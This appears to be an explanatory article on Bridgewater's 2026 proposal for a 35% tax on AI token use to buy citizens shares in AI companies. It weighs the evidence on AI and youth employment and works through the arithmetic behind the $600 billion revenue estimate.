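# Bridgewater's proposal for an AI token tax to buy citizens shares in AI companies

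## What Bridgewater proposed

In 2026 the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates proposed a "token tax" on the use of artificial intelligence. Bridgewater estimates that a rate of 35% could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give the shares to citizens. The New York Post reported the plan on 5 October, and the trade press covered it the next day, most fully in Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*.

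Besides the tax and the share purchases, Bridgewater's executives want lower taxes on workers, support for people who lose their jobs to automation, closer supervision of the companies with the most computing power, and regular government interviews with AI laboratory staff. No government has tried using a tax on AI tokens to buy its citizens shares in AI companies.

### Tokens, shares and cash

A token is a small unit of text or other data that AI models process and produce, often a word or part of one. When someone asks a chatbot a question, both the question and the answer are made up of tokens. Engineers call this step inference, which means running a trained model to produce output rather than training it. Developers charge business customers by the token for much of their use, so a tax authority could use the token as a unit of tax, much as it uses the litre to tax petrol.

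Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define token taxes as usage-based surcharges on inference at the point of sale. They worry that automation will erode living standards, the power of citizens and the tax base, which is the activity a government can tax. A developer would owe a token tax on every sale, even in a year when it lost money, unlike a tax on profits. A business that now spends $1,000 a month on an AI service would pay $1,350 if the developer passed on all of a 35% tax, and less if the developer absorbed part of it.

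The other half of the plan would have citizens own shares in AI companies directly. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It may entitle the holder to dividends (a portion of the profits), votes at shareholders' meetings, both or neither, and its price rises and falls with what investors expect the company to earn. Governments that want a whole population to own shares usually consider a public wealth fund, which holds investments on the population's behalf. The news syndicator ArcaMax reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has recommended such a fund for AI. The fund's managers keep the shares, and the public benefits through payments or public spending.

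Bridgewater contrasts its plan with universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a work requirement. According to Hedgeweek, Jensen prefers shares because they give people a larger part in the economy and leave politicians less say over how and when the benefits arrive.

### The firm and its executives

Bridgewater is a hedge fund firm that Ray Dalio founded in 1975. Hedge funds invest pooled money, mostly from institutions and wealthy people, with more freedom than ordinary investment funds have. Bridgewater describes itself as a "global macro" firm, meaning it trades more on its view of whole economies than on the merits of single companies. It manages over $100 billion for large institutional investors and also circulates its research to policymakers.

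Greg Jensen is Bridgewater's managing chief investment officer and sits on its board. According to the firm's profile page, *Greg Jensen*, he joined in 1996 from Dartmouth College, where he studied economics and applied mathematics, and he runs AIA Labs, an in-house venture that applies AI to financial markets. The page also lists charitable work around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources) and the safe development of AI. He wrote the policy proposals with Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive.

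Jensen had been writing about the economics of AI for some years before he proposed an AI tax. In November 2023 he and two colleagues asked what would happen to companies and the economy if the marginal cost of cognitive tasks fell to zero, and they sketched an extreme case of "explosive growth". In September 2024 he predicted that the AI bubble was still to come. In January 2026 he and two colleagues, one of them Danny DeBois, wrote that capital spending on AI would significantly support American growth and that markets had not priced in many of the consequences. The publications of the summer of 2026 turned from these investors' questions about growth and prices to what governments should do.

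### From a client note to Washington

Bridgewater's three co-chief investment officers, Bob Prince, Jensen and Karen Karniol-Tambour, opened that summer's series on 27 July 2026 by warning clients that government involvement could slow the progress and adoption of AI and make investors less certain. According to Arasu Kannagi Basil of Reuters, they wrote that regulation has a crucial part to play in making harmful outcomes less likely, but that it could also destabilise the cycle of capital spending on AI by lowering the return on capital or making the distant future harder for long-term investors to judge. The expansion now needs a great deal of capital and depends on people's willingness to finance it.

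Jensen repeated both parts of this argument the next day in *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), a recorded excerpt from a quarterly call. He said that more capable models bring greater safety risks, which strengthen the case for regulation. He then listed regulation, slow adoption and competition from cheaper models as threats to leading AI laboratories' revenue growth, and said the laboratories were about to face a capital crunch.

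Bridgewater published the policy paper on 4 August, eight days after the client note. Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* lists it as "Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime", by Jensen, Bar Dea, DeBois and Alexa Rozario. According to the firm's one-sentence summary, the paper explains why immediate policy action is necessary to realise AI's full potential by reducing the risks of widespread social disruption and catastrophic accidents. The summary does not mention a tax. The 35% rate and the $600 billion figure come from the October press reports.

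Those reports describe a "recent paper" without giving its title, but it is almost certainly the August paper. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) attributes the proposals to a paper by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives that called for immediate policy action. The August paper has the same authors and states its purpose in nearly the same words. Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence*, the firm's dated list of its publications on the subject, shows no other paper between 4 August and the Post's story, only a recorded discussion. The proposal therefore dates from August, and the press brought it to a wider audience in October.

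The July note's forecast of what policy would do to markets counts against the August paper's recommendation, although the two are consistent. A 35% tax would lower the return on capital in AI unless developers could pass all of it on to customers without losing sales, and the co-chief investment officers had just named a lower return as one way government could upset the investment cycle. Jensen and Bar Dea's main reply is that governments that wait until AI is more deeply embedded in businesses and society will find its disruptive effects considerably harder to address.

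The two men then took the argument to a wider public, publishing a guest essay in The New York Times on 14 August about why present choices will decide whether people share broadly in AI's benefits. On 27 August they and their colleague Jim Haskel discussed regulation, the danger of a major safety incident and preparations for job losses. Jensen appeared on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast on 11 September, in an episode mostly about catastrophe. According to McIntyre's *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (2026), Jensen argues that the danger follows once people can build an intelligence that is smarter than they are and pursues its own goals, and that government may need to slow AI's advance to put guardrails in place. A 17 September interview with The Information, a technology news site, covered the concentration of computing power.

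On 5 October the New York Post reported that Bridgewater had informally discussed its proposals with policymakers from both parties in Washington. HedgeCo.Net calls this lobbying. Neither trade account names a politician who took part or one who has agreed to sponsor the plan. On 26 October Jensen and Bar Dea published a guest essay in The Economist, in which they responded to people who doubt the need for new rules and set out principles for regulating well.

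Others had proposed similar measures before Bridgewater. In April 2026 Alex Bores, then running for federal office, published a plan for an "AI dividend" funded by a token tax, public equity in the leading AI firms and changes to the tax code, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores called the tax "modest" and would start payments only if AI meaningfully displaced American workers. No such trigger appears in the reports of Bridgewater's plan, and the plan's 35% rate is high compared with most consumption taxes. Bill Gates and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have also backed token taxes, according to a New York Times DealBook piece excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*.

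### The whole package

The table separates the recommendations that the press attributes to Bridgewater's proposals in general from those that Jensen made in his September interview.

| Recommendation | What it would involve | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A 35% levy on AI use | October press reports |
| Shares for citizens | Purchases of shares in leading AI companies, for distribution to citizens | October press reports |
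| Tax cuts for workers | Lower taxes on labour, with token tax revenue making up the loss | October press reports |
| Help for displaced workers | Support for people whose jobs go to automation | October press reports |
| Supervision of large compute holders | Extra scrutiny of companies with more than about 5% of US or global compute | September interview; October press reports |
| Limit on compute | A possible ceiling on what one company may hold | September interview |
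| Standards for models | Regulatory standards for any model that enters the US | September interview |
| Interviews at laboratories | Regular government interviews with staff about the risks of new models and the measures against them | October press reports |

Bridgewater justifies the tax cuts by arguing that work done by AI should not be taxed less than work done by humans, which is subject to payroll tax. In the United States, employers and workers each pay 7.65% of most wages in payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, the federal programmes for pensions and older people's health care. When a company replaces $1,000 of an employee's wages with $1,000 of AI services, it no longer pays $76.50 in payroll tax, and the government also loses the employee's $76.50.

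Matching the payroll tax would justify a rate of about 15% on AI use. To justify 35% the same way, Bridgewater would have to count workers' income tax as well. Otherwise it needs another reason for the higher rate, such as raising enough money to buy the shares.

Jensen would have regulators treat the largest holders of compute much as they treat "systemically important" banks, which they watch more closely than others because the failure of one could bring down much of the financial system. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, most of it specialised chips in data centres. He gave 5% of the world total as an example of where the line might fall. In *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源*, an article on the interview for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Yang Chen points out that such a rule would cover any company with enough computing resources, not only model developers.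 If it applied only to companies with more than 5%, it could cover at most nineteen at a time.

Jensen went further in the same interview and said he would accept a cap on compute. He compared it to position limits, which stop a single trader in some financial markets from holding too much of one contract. He expects a small number of companies to control a substantial share of the world's compute within a few years. The supervision and the cap both address the power of those companies. The token tax would leave that power largely unchanged, because a company could pay the tax in full and keep adding data centres.

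The interviews with laboratory staff are the only item that deals directly with safety. Their value would depend on whether employees could speak freely, and neither trade press account mentions legal protection for those who do.

### What the plan leaves open

The published accounts give a rate and a total but few other details of the tax. The percentage rate suggests an ad valorem tax, which is a share of the price, rather than a specific tax, which is a fixed sum per unit. The choice matters because token prices can change quickly. If the price halved, revenue per token would also halve under an ad valorem tax but stay the same under a specific tax.

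Some AI use has no price. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, and a company that runs its own model for its staff buys no tokens. Neither does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on their own hardware. A tax on sales would not cover this use, while a tax on the tokens themselves would require the government to measure them. Critics quoted in the press coverage doubt that metering AI use for tax purposes is practical. It is also unclear from the accounts who would send the money to the tax authority and how the tax would treat foreign models.

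The revenue figure is also ambiguous. "As much as $600 billion by 2030" could mean $600 billion a year by the end of the decade or $600 billion in total by then. At a 35% rate, raising that much would require about $1.7 trillion of taxable spending on AI, in a single year under the first reading or in total by 2030 under the second.

Hedgeweek reports that the revenue would buy shares and could also lower taxes on workers and support those displaced. Together, these three uses could receive at most $600 billion. The amount available for shares depends on how the revenue is divided, and neither trade account gives that split.

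Neither account lists the "leading AI companies" or explains how the government would price shares in private companies, which do not trade on an exchange. If the government bought newly issued shares, the money would go to the AI companies, so the industry would get back as capital much of the tax it had just paid. If it bought existing shares, the money would go to the investors who own them, and the companies would benefit only to the extent that the purchases raised their share prices. Who receives the money is relevant to another objection in the press coverage, that compulsory government purchases of AI shares would amount to further public support for the industry.

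It is also unclear whether the shares would carry votes, whether children would receive them, and whether they would be handed out once or every year. Citizens might have to hold their shares for years, or they might be free to sell them at once, in which case the plan would work much like a cash payment for anyone who did.

### Bridgewater's own interest

Bridgewater invests in the markets that its plan would change. According to HedgeCo.Net, the firm responds that it would itself be subject to the taxes and regulations it recommends. Jensen describes Bridgewater as one of the most advanced users of AI in finance, with very large investments in the technology, and a heavy user would pay a lot under a tax on AI use. The response is weaker for the regulations, since a hedge fund is unlikely to hold 5% of the world's compute or run a laboratory whose staff the government would want to interview.

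Observers quoted by the Post said that smoother, less contested adoption of AI could help Bridgewater's investments in the sector. The share purchases could also benefit the firm or its executives if they already own AI shares, because a government that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on those shares would tend to push up their price. Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026) reports that Jensen was an early investor in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether he still holds those stakes. Bridgewater's promise to pay the tax like everyone else does not address these possible gains, because it concerns only what the firm would lose under the plan.

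By the reasoning of the July note to clients, the tax could also hurt Bridgewater, because a lower return on AI capital would hurt anyone with money in the sector. Which effect would be larger depends on what the firm owns when the policy takes effect, and its research is a poor guide to its holdings. In *Important Disclosures and Other Information*, the standard notice attached to its publications, Bridgewater says that its actual investment positions "may, and often will, vary from its conclusions".

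## Evidence on jobs and on who gains from AI

Bridgewater's case for acting now depends on its claim that disruption from AI will be much harder to deal with later. Hedgeweek reports this claim but gives no supporting data. The disruption the firm's executives have in mind includes job losses, a shift in income from wages to company owners, and control of compute by a few firms. These could happen separately. If AI enriched shareholders while nearly everyone kept a job, unemployment would be a poor guide to whether citizens need shares.

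So far, researchers have found fewer openings for young workers in some occupations but no widespread job losses. Share ownership was already very unequal before the AI boom, so most of what AI adds to share prices will go to the rich unless governments intervene.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed group of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could do the tasks involved, then measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

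By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment was therefore 19% lower in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

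People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the gap barely affects the totals. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Total employment in the 22 to 25 age group fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A count of layoffs would miss most of the people who lost out, because they were never hired.

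Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the paper's best evidence that AI caused the decline, since neither higher interest rates nor remote working would obviously produce that pattern.

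*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found something similar in France. It compared occupations by how easily generative AI can do or assist with their tasks. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the more exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that report heavy use of AI does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

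### What else could explain the gap

Occupations were not exposed to AI at random. The more exposed ones employ more graduates, tend to pay more and allow more remote work, among other differences. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences.

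| Adjustment | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little, but accounting for education cuts it by half or more. Of the four estimates that account for education, only the 9.1 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only by a lenient standard.

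How to interpret those smaller numbers depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged students' education and employers became warier of new graduates, young people in exposed occupations would have received fewer offers even without AI, and the adjustment correctly removes that effect. But AI may also be best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, education is part of the reason these jobs are exposed, and adjusting for it hides some of AI's effect. The payroll records don't show which explanation is right.

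The effects of remote work are also hard to separate from those of AI, because many jobs that can be done remotely are also exposed to AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this point about France and reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations there. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements from the United States, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found a link with AI, so the results may differ because the studies used different data.

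Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the idea that the pattern is an early sign of AI displacing workers. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and exposed occupations were already losing ground after doing unusually well in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, youth employment in the most exposed rose about 13 points above its earlier level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 are harder to explain that way, since the decline continued for more than three years after the gain had disappeared. The table's adjustment for interest rates is less reliable than it looks because the measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

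A larger problem is that the gap nearly disappears in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. The 19% figure may therefore be accurate for these firms but much too high for the country.

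Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would bring researchers closer to knowing whether AI causes job losses, but firms choose whether to adopt it. Falling sales might lead a company both to buy AI tools and to stop hiring. A firm that uses AI successfully might also take customers from a rival that never used it, and the resulting job losses would appear among the non-users.

### Bridgewater's forecast for the near term

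In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, a 2026 excerpt from Bridgewater's own research for clients, Jensen called the risk of an escalation in job displacement that year "modest". He cited a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 20% of American firms had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Of the firms that used it, more than 90% said it had not affected their employment in the past six months. Among the rest, more had added workers than had cut them.

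These percentages count firms, so a shop with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Surveys that leave out the smallest firms show much wider use. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a survey of about 7,000 French firms. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI in early 2026, although much of that use was limited or experimental. Only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

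Jensen also gave reasons why displacement was not imminent. A shortage of compute was holding back adoption, and he expected it to last well into 2027 or longer. The sectors whose revenues are most vulnerable to AI employ only about 15% of American workers. Companies were also creating work for people who could build AI into their operations. Sales were growing in more than 80% of sectors, and companies have often waited for a downturn before using new technology to replace staff.

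If he is right about downturns, the current calm is weak evidence about the next recession. Many companies could discover at the same time that they can manage with fewer people, and Congress would then have to design a response during a slump. In Bridgewater's labour research, this is the best argument for urgency. The forecast is compatible with the August paper, which looks further ahead, but it is not evidence that displaced workers need hundreds of billions of dollars now.

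### Who receives the income

Labour's share of income is the portion of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. For American businesses outside farming, it averaged about 63% between 1947 and 2000 and had fallen to about 54% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot be the main cause. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, among other things.

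Pay records do not yet show AI pushing wages down either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where AI exposure is highest.

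In Genre and Parpais's French survey, the firms that expected higher productivity and slightly fewer jobs did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If they are right, customers will receive little of the gain. The rest would go to the firms' owners, their remaining staff or the companies that sell them AI.

The richest tenth of American households held about 87% of shares and mutual funds in 2024, and the poorer half held about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's household wealth accounts. Those figures exclude shares in workplace pension plans, so they understate how much middle-wealth households own. The Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey, which included retirement accounts, found that 58% of families owned some shares.

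Suppose AI added $1 trillion to the value of the shares that American households own, in proportion to their present holdings. The richest tenth, about 13 million households, would gain roughly $65,000 each on average. The poorer half, about 66 million households, would gain roughly $150 each, and this gap would arise even if no one lost a job.

The real distribution could be even more unequal, because much of the growth in AI companies' value has come while they were privately held. Founders, employees, investment funds and wealthy individuals can usually buy or earn shares at that stage, but most savers cannot. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites an estimate that private firms held 19% of American corporate capital in 2025, up from 8% in 2000.

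Some of the gains will go to charity. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business, and that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The donors will decide how to use that money, whereas a citizen with shares could spend the proceeds on anything.

These figures are Bridgewater's strongest evidence, but they support a broader policy than the one it proposes. Share ownership was unequal long before generative AI, and a fund that owned the whole stock market would also give citizens a stake. To justify buying shares in AI companies in particular, Bridgewater would have to show that the gains from AI will go mainly to those companies rather than to the businesses that use their models.

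### Control of compute

Jensen's warning that a few companies will soon control much of the world's compute is a forecast, and the press accounts include no company-by-company figures to compare with his 5% threshold. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already own a large part of the world's AI chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so a rule based on ownership could cover their suppliers and miss the AI labs.

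Jensen describes a "massive supply/demand imbalance in compute", which is a reason to care about concentration. While chips are scarce, their owners can choose whom to serve and charge high prices. If supply caught up, a company with the same share of chips would have less power over its customers. Regulators would therefore need to know both how many chips each company controls and whether its customers could go elsewhere. Companies publish what they spend on data centres but seldom how many chips they run.

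### Whether to wait

Forecasts of job losses from AI differ too much to settle the timing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes three groups of experts. One expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within about a decade, another expects gradual change over several decades, and the third expects AI to create more work than it destroys. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics known for his scepticism about AI's productivity gains, told Guggenheim that AI could definitely do 10% of jobs or tasks within ten years, but he considers it unrealistic that it will do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Even 10% would be very disruptive, although employers do not always eliminate a job as soon as a machine can do it.

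A government that waits can aim its policies at the problems that appear. If AI mainly makes it harder for young people to start a career, for instance, subsidised first jobs might help them more than shares would. Waiting also avoids the cost of a large tax if the worst forecasts are wrong.

As a counterpoint, Dynan and colleagues cite the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. Much of the policy debate came only after the damage to workers and their towns was entrenched. Dynan and colleagues worry more about a future in which nearly all the extra income goes to people who own capital. By the time this was clear in the data, those owners might be powerful enough to block any remedy. This argument supports Bridgewater's claim better than those Bridgewater has given in the published accounts, but it rests on one historical comparison and a plausible view of politics.

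Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, also rejects a "wait-and-see approach" in Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* and wants policies that governments can speed up or adjust as events unfold. Dynan and colleagues suggest such a policy, in which the government would make modest purchases of shares now and could buy more later. They think the cost of starting small might be low, though they do not estimate it. Their argument for starting small does not apply to a 35% tax, which would be a large intervention from its first day.

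Congress could also pass a law now that takes effect only if the job market worsens. Anthropic has proposed a plan that uses unemployment as the trigger. That trigger could easily miss the pattern in the payroll data, where total youth employment has hardly changed and the harm is in jobs that employers never offered. A trigger based on hiring rates for people under 26 would react sooner, but an ordinary hiring slowdown could also set it off.

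Dynan and colleagues suggest a trigger for share purchases based on capital's share of national income. Investors buy shares in anticipation of profits, so prices would probably rise before the national accounts showed the change, and the government would pay more. That is a reason to buy early only if the government expects larger AI profits than investors do, because today's prices already reflect the profits investors expect.

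Better data could narrow these disagreements. Government payroll records linked to each firm's actual spending on AI would show whether hiring falls after adoption, and by how much at firms of every size. The next recession will show whether employers refill exposed jobs once sales recover. If they do not, and the gap spreads to workers in their thirties, the case for help before mass unemployment will be much stronger. AI companies' profit margins are the figures to watch for the share purchases. If competition drives down the price of AI, most of the benefit will go to the people and businesses that use it, and shares in the developers would be a poor way to spread it.

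## Where the $600 billion estimate could come from

The number of shares Bridgewater's plan could buy depends on how much the tax would raise. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net give the $600 billion estimate in nearly the same words, and neither explains how Bridgewater arrived at it. They also do not report when the tax would start, how much AI spending it would cover or how much Bridgewater expects it to reduce AI use. The only way to judge the figure is to work backwards from it to the assumptions it would require.

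A 35% tax would raise $600 billion if pre-tax spending on AI were about $1.7 trillion. US GDP was a little over $30 trillion in 2025.

### One year or several

If Bridgewater means $600 billion a year, customers would have to spend that $1.7 trillion in 2030 alone. If it means a total, and the tax started in January 2027, spending would have to average about $430 billion a year over four years.

Spending would probably rise over those years. If it grew by 50% a year, it could start at $211 billion in 2027 and reach $712 billion in 2030, when the tax would raise about $250 billion. If it doubled every year, it could start at $114 billion but would have to reach $914 billion in 2030, when the tax would raise $320 billion. If the tax took effect only in 2028, the target would be harder to reach, because spending would have to average about $570 billion a year.

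The wording slightly favours a total over several years, since American budget estimates usually add up several years and people normally add "a year" when they mean an annual sum. But Bridgewater may have meant the tax's annual yield once AI had spread through the economy, and the press accounts don't rule that out. "As much as" suggests that $600 billion is the top of a range, and neither outlet gives the bottom.

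### The AI market now and in 2030

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and said in March 2026 that its revenue was $2 billion a month. Anthropic said in April that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Their combined revenue in the spring of 2026 was therefore about $54 billion a year. A base of $1.7 trillion is 32 times that, although the multiple shrinks as their revenue grows.

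Other companies sell AI too, but adding up every company's revenue would overstate the tax base. Suppose a business pays Amazon $100 to use a Claude model through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon passes $70 to Anthropic, and Anthropic spends $40 renting Amazon's chips. These payments add up to $210, but a tax at the point of sale would apply only to the customer's $100.

The base also depends on what the government counts as AI use. In January 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $2.5 trillion on AI that year, but more than half of that was for infrastructure such as servers, which AI companies buy so they can sell AI use later. Gartner put AI software at about $450 billion, but much of that is ordinary business software with AI features added. If the government taxed the full price of such software, the base would be many times larger than if it taxed only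 payments for running models.

Early in 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030. Six companies of that size would provide a tax base of about $1.7 trillion if all their customers were American. Governments usually exempt exports from consumption taxes, so if half of the companies' sales were abroad, they would need about $3.4 trillion of worldwide revenue to provide the same American base.

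The growth rate the market would need depends on its present size, which no official statistic measures. The table shows the annual growth needed from each of four possible levels of taxable American spending in 2026.

| Taxable spending in 2026 | Growth needed for $600 billion in 2030 alone | Growth needed for $600 billion in total, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 103% a year | 68% a year |
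| $200 billion | 71% a year | 33% a year |
| $300 billion | 55% a year | 15% a year |
| $400 billion | 44% a year | 3% a year |

AI developers have grown faster than any rate in the table, but from a much smaller base. Reaching $1.7 trillion would require customers to find a great deal of new money, by cutting other costs (mostly wages) or selling more. The total is much easier to reach, because it would need little growth under a broad definition of AI use and ambitious but believable growth under a narrow one.

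Investment plans are some evidence that large companies expect a market of this size. Jensen, in *How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase*, expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, compared with $410 billion in 2025. The companies have since raised those plans. If they kept investing $650 billion a year in equipment that lasted about five years, they would eventually need at least that much annual revenue to replace it, before paying for electricity or staff. But part of the investment serves search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, and a tax on AI use would not reach most of the revenue from those businesses. Companies can also invest more than demand turns out to justify.

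Bridgewater's *The Accelerating Resource Grabs in AI and Modern Mercantilism*, a summary of a letter to clients, gives another reason to expect growth. The co-chief investment officers wrote that coding tools and other AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had caused an "explosion in inference demand". They did not expect there to be enough compute both to meet this demand and to train developers' next models. A shortage limits how many tokens developers can sell but also keeps prices high, so it could shrink or enlarge the tax base.

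Jensen was more cautious in his July talk, warning of threats to the laboratories' revenue growth. Small changes in annual growth make a large difference over four years. If spending started at $200 billion in 2026 and grew by 71% a year, it would reach $1.7 trillion. At 50% a year, it would reach about $1 trillion, and the tax would raise $354 billion. At 40%, it would reach $768 billion, and the tax would raise $269 billion, less than half the $600 billion estimate.

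### What the 35% applies to

Americans usually state a sales tax as a percentage of the price before tax, but some governments state certain taxes as a percentage of the price including tax. If Bridgewater used the second method, customers would pay $1.7 trillion in total and sellers would keep about $1.1 trillion.

Press accounts call the tax a "35% levy" without specifying which price the rate applies to. The calculations below use the price before tax, so a $1,000 bill would rise to $1,350. If the rate applied to the price including tax, the same bill would rise to $1,538, and the government would collect 54 cents for every dollar the seller kept. The market needed to raise $600 billion would then be about a third smaller.

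Either version is far above the other rates under discussion. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge major AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower and would rise with unemployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested 3% of revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use.

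Bridgewater's $600 billion estimate depends on a high tax rate as well as a large market. A 3% tax on $1.7 trillion of AI spending would raise about $51 billion, and a 10% tax about $171 billion. For a 3% tax to raise $600 billion, AI spending would have to reach $20 trillion, roughly two-thirds of US GDP in 2025.

### How much use would fall

All these sums assume that customers would buy as much AI with the tax as without it. In economists' terms, they assume that the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%, is zero.

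A 35% price rise is equivalent to about thirty successive rises of 1%. At an elasticity of 1, each of these would cut the remaining use by about 1%, for a total fall of 26%. To find the revenue for any constant elasticity, divide the revenue without a fall in use by 1.35 raised to the power of the elasticity. If Bridgewater's $600 billion ignores any fall in use and developers pass the whole tax on to customers, the results are:

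| Price elasticity | Fall in use | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $600 billion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $516 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $444 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $329 billion |

If Bridgewater has already allowed for lower use, the $600 billion estimate doesn't need to be reduced, but the market without the tax would have to be larger than $1.7 trillion. At an elasticity of 1, that market would have to be about $2.3 trillion.

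A lower rate would shrink the tax base less. With an elasticity of 2, a 3% tax would cut use by only about 6% and raise $48 billion. Bridgewater's rate is nearly twelve times as high but would raise only about seven times as much. Even so, a lower rate could raise more than Bridgewater's only if the elasticity were above about 3.9.

Economists have only begun to measure the elasticity of demand for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, estimates the short-run elasticity at just above 1, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A 2025 study by OpenRouter found that cheaper models were used barely more than expensive ones. But expensive models tend to be better, which could hide the effect of price, so that comparison is a poor guide to what would happen if every model became more expensive at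 once.

If the short-run figure holds, $444 billion is a better central estimate than $600 billion. The response could be larger after a few years, because companies would have time to shorten the text they send to models, move routine work to cheaper models, or run open-weight models on their own hardware. Switching to a cheaper model would reduce the revenue from a percentage tax even if the company used as many tokens as before.

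Where AI replaces expensive labour, however, demand might not fall much. If a model can do $1,000 of an employee's work for $200, a 35% tax raises the cost to $270, which is still far cheaper than the employee. Customers would cut back most on uses that are barely worth their present price, such as summaries that few people read. The elasticity in 2030 will therefore depend on how AI use is split between these two kinds of work, which data from 2025 cannot show.

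Developers might also absorb the tax. If compute is so scarce that they already charge as much as they can without leaving chips idle, they cannot raise prices further. Customers would still pay $1.7 trillion, and the tax would come out of that sum. For every $1.35 customers spent, developers would keep $1 and the government would receive 35 cents, for a total of $444 billion. Full pass-through with an elasticity of 1 would raise the same revenue, because customers' total spending stays the same in both cases. If the shortage of compute lasts as long as Jensen expects, developers may absorb much of the tax in its first years.

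### Falling token prices

The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of AI at a given level of quality was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Customers' bills have not fallen in the same way, because people have moved to newer models and used far more tokens.

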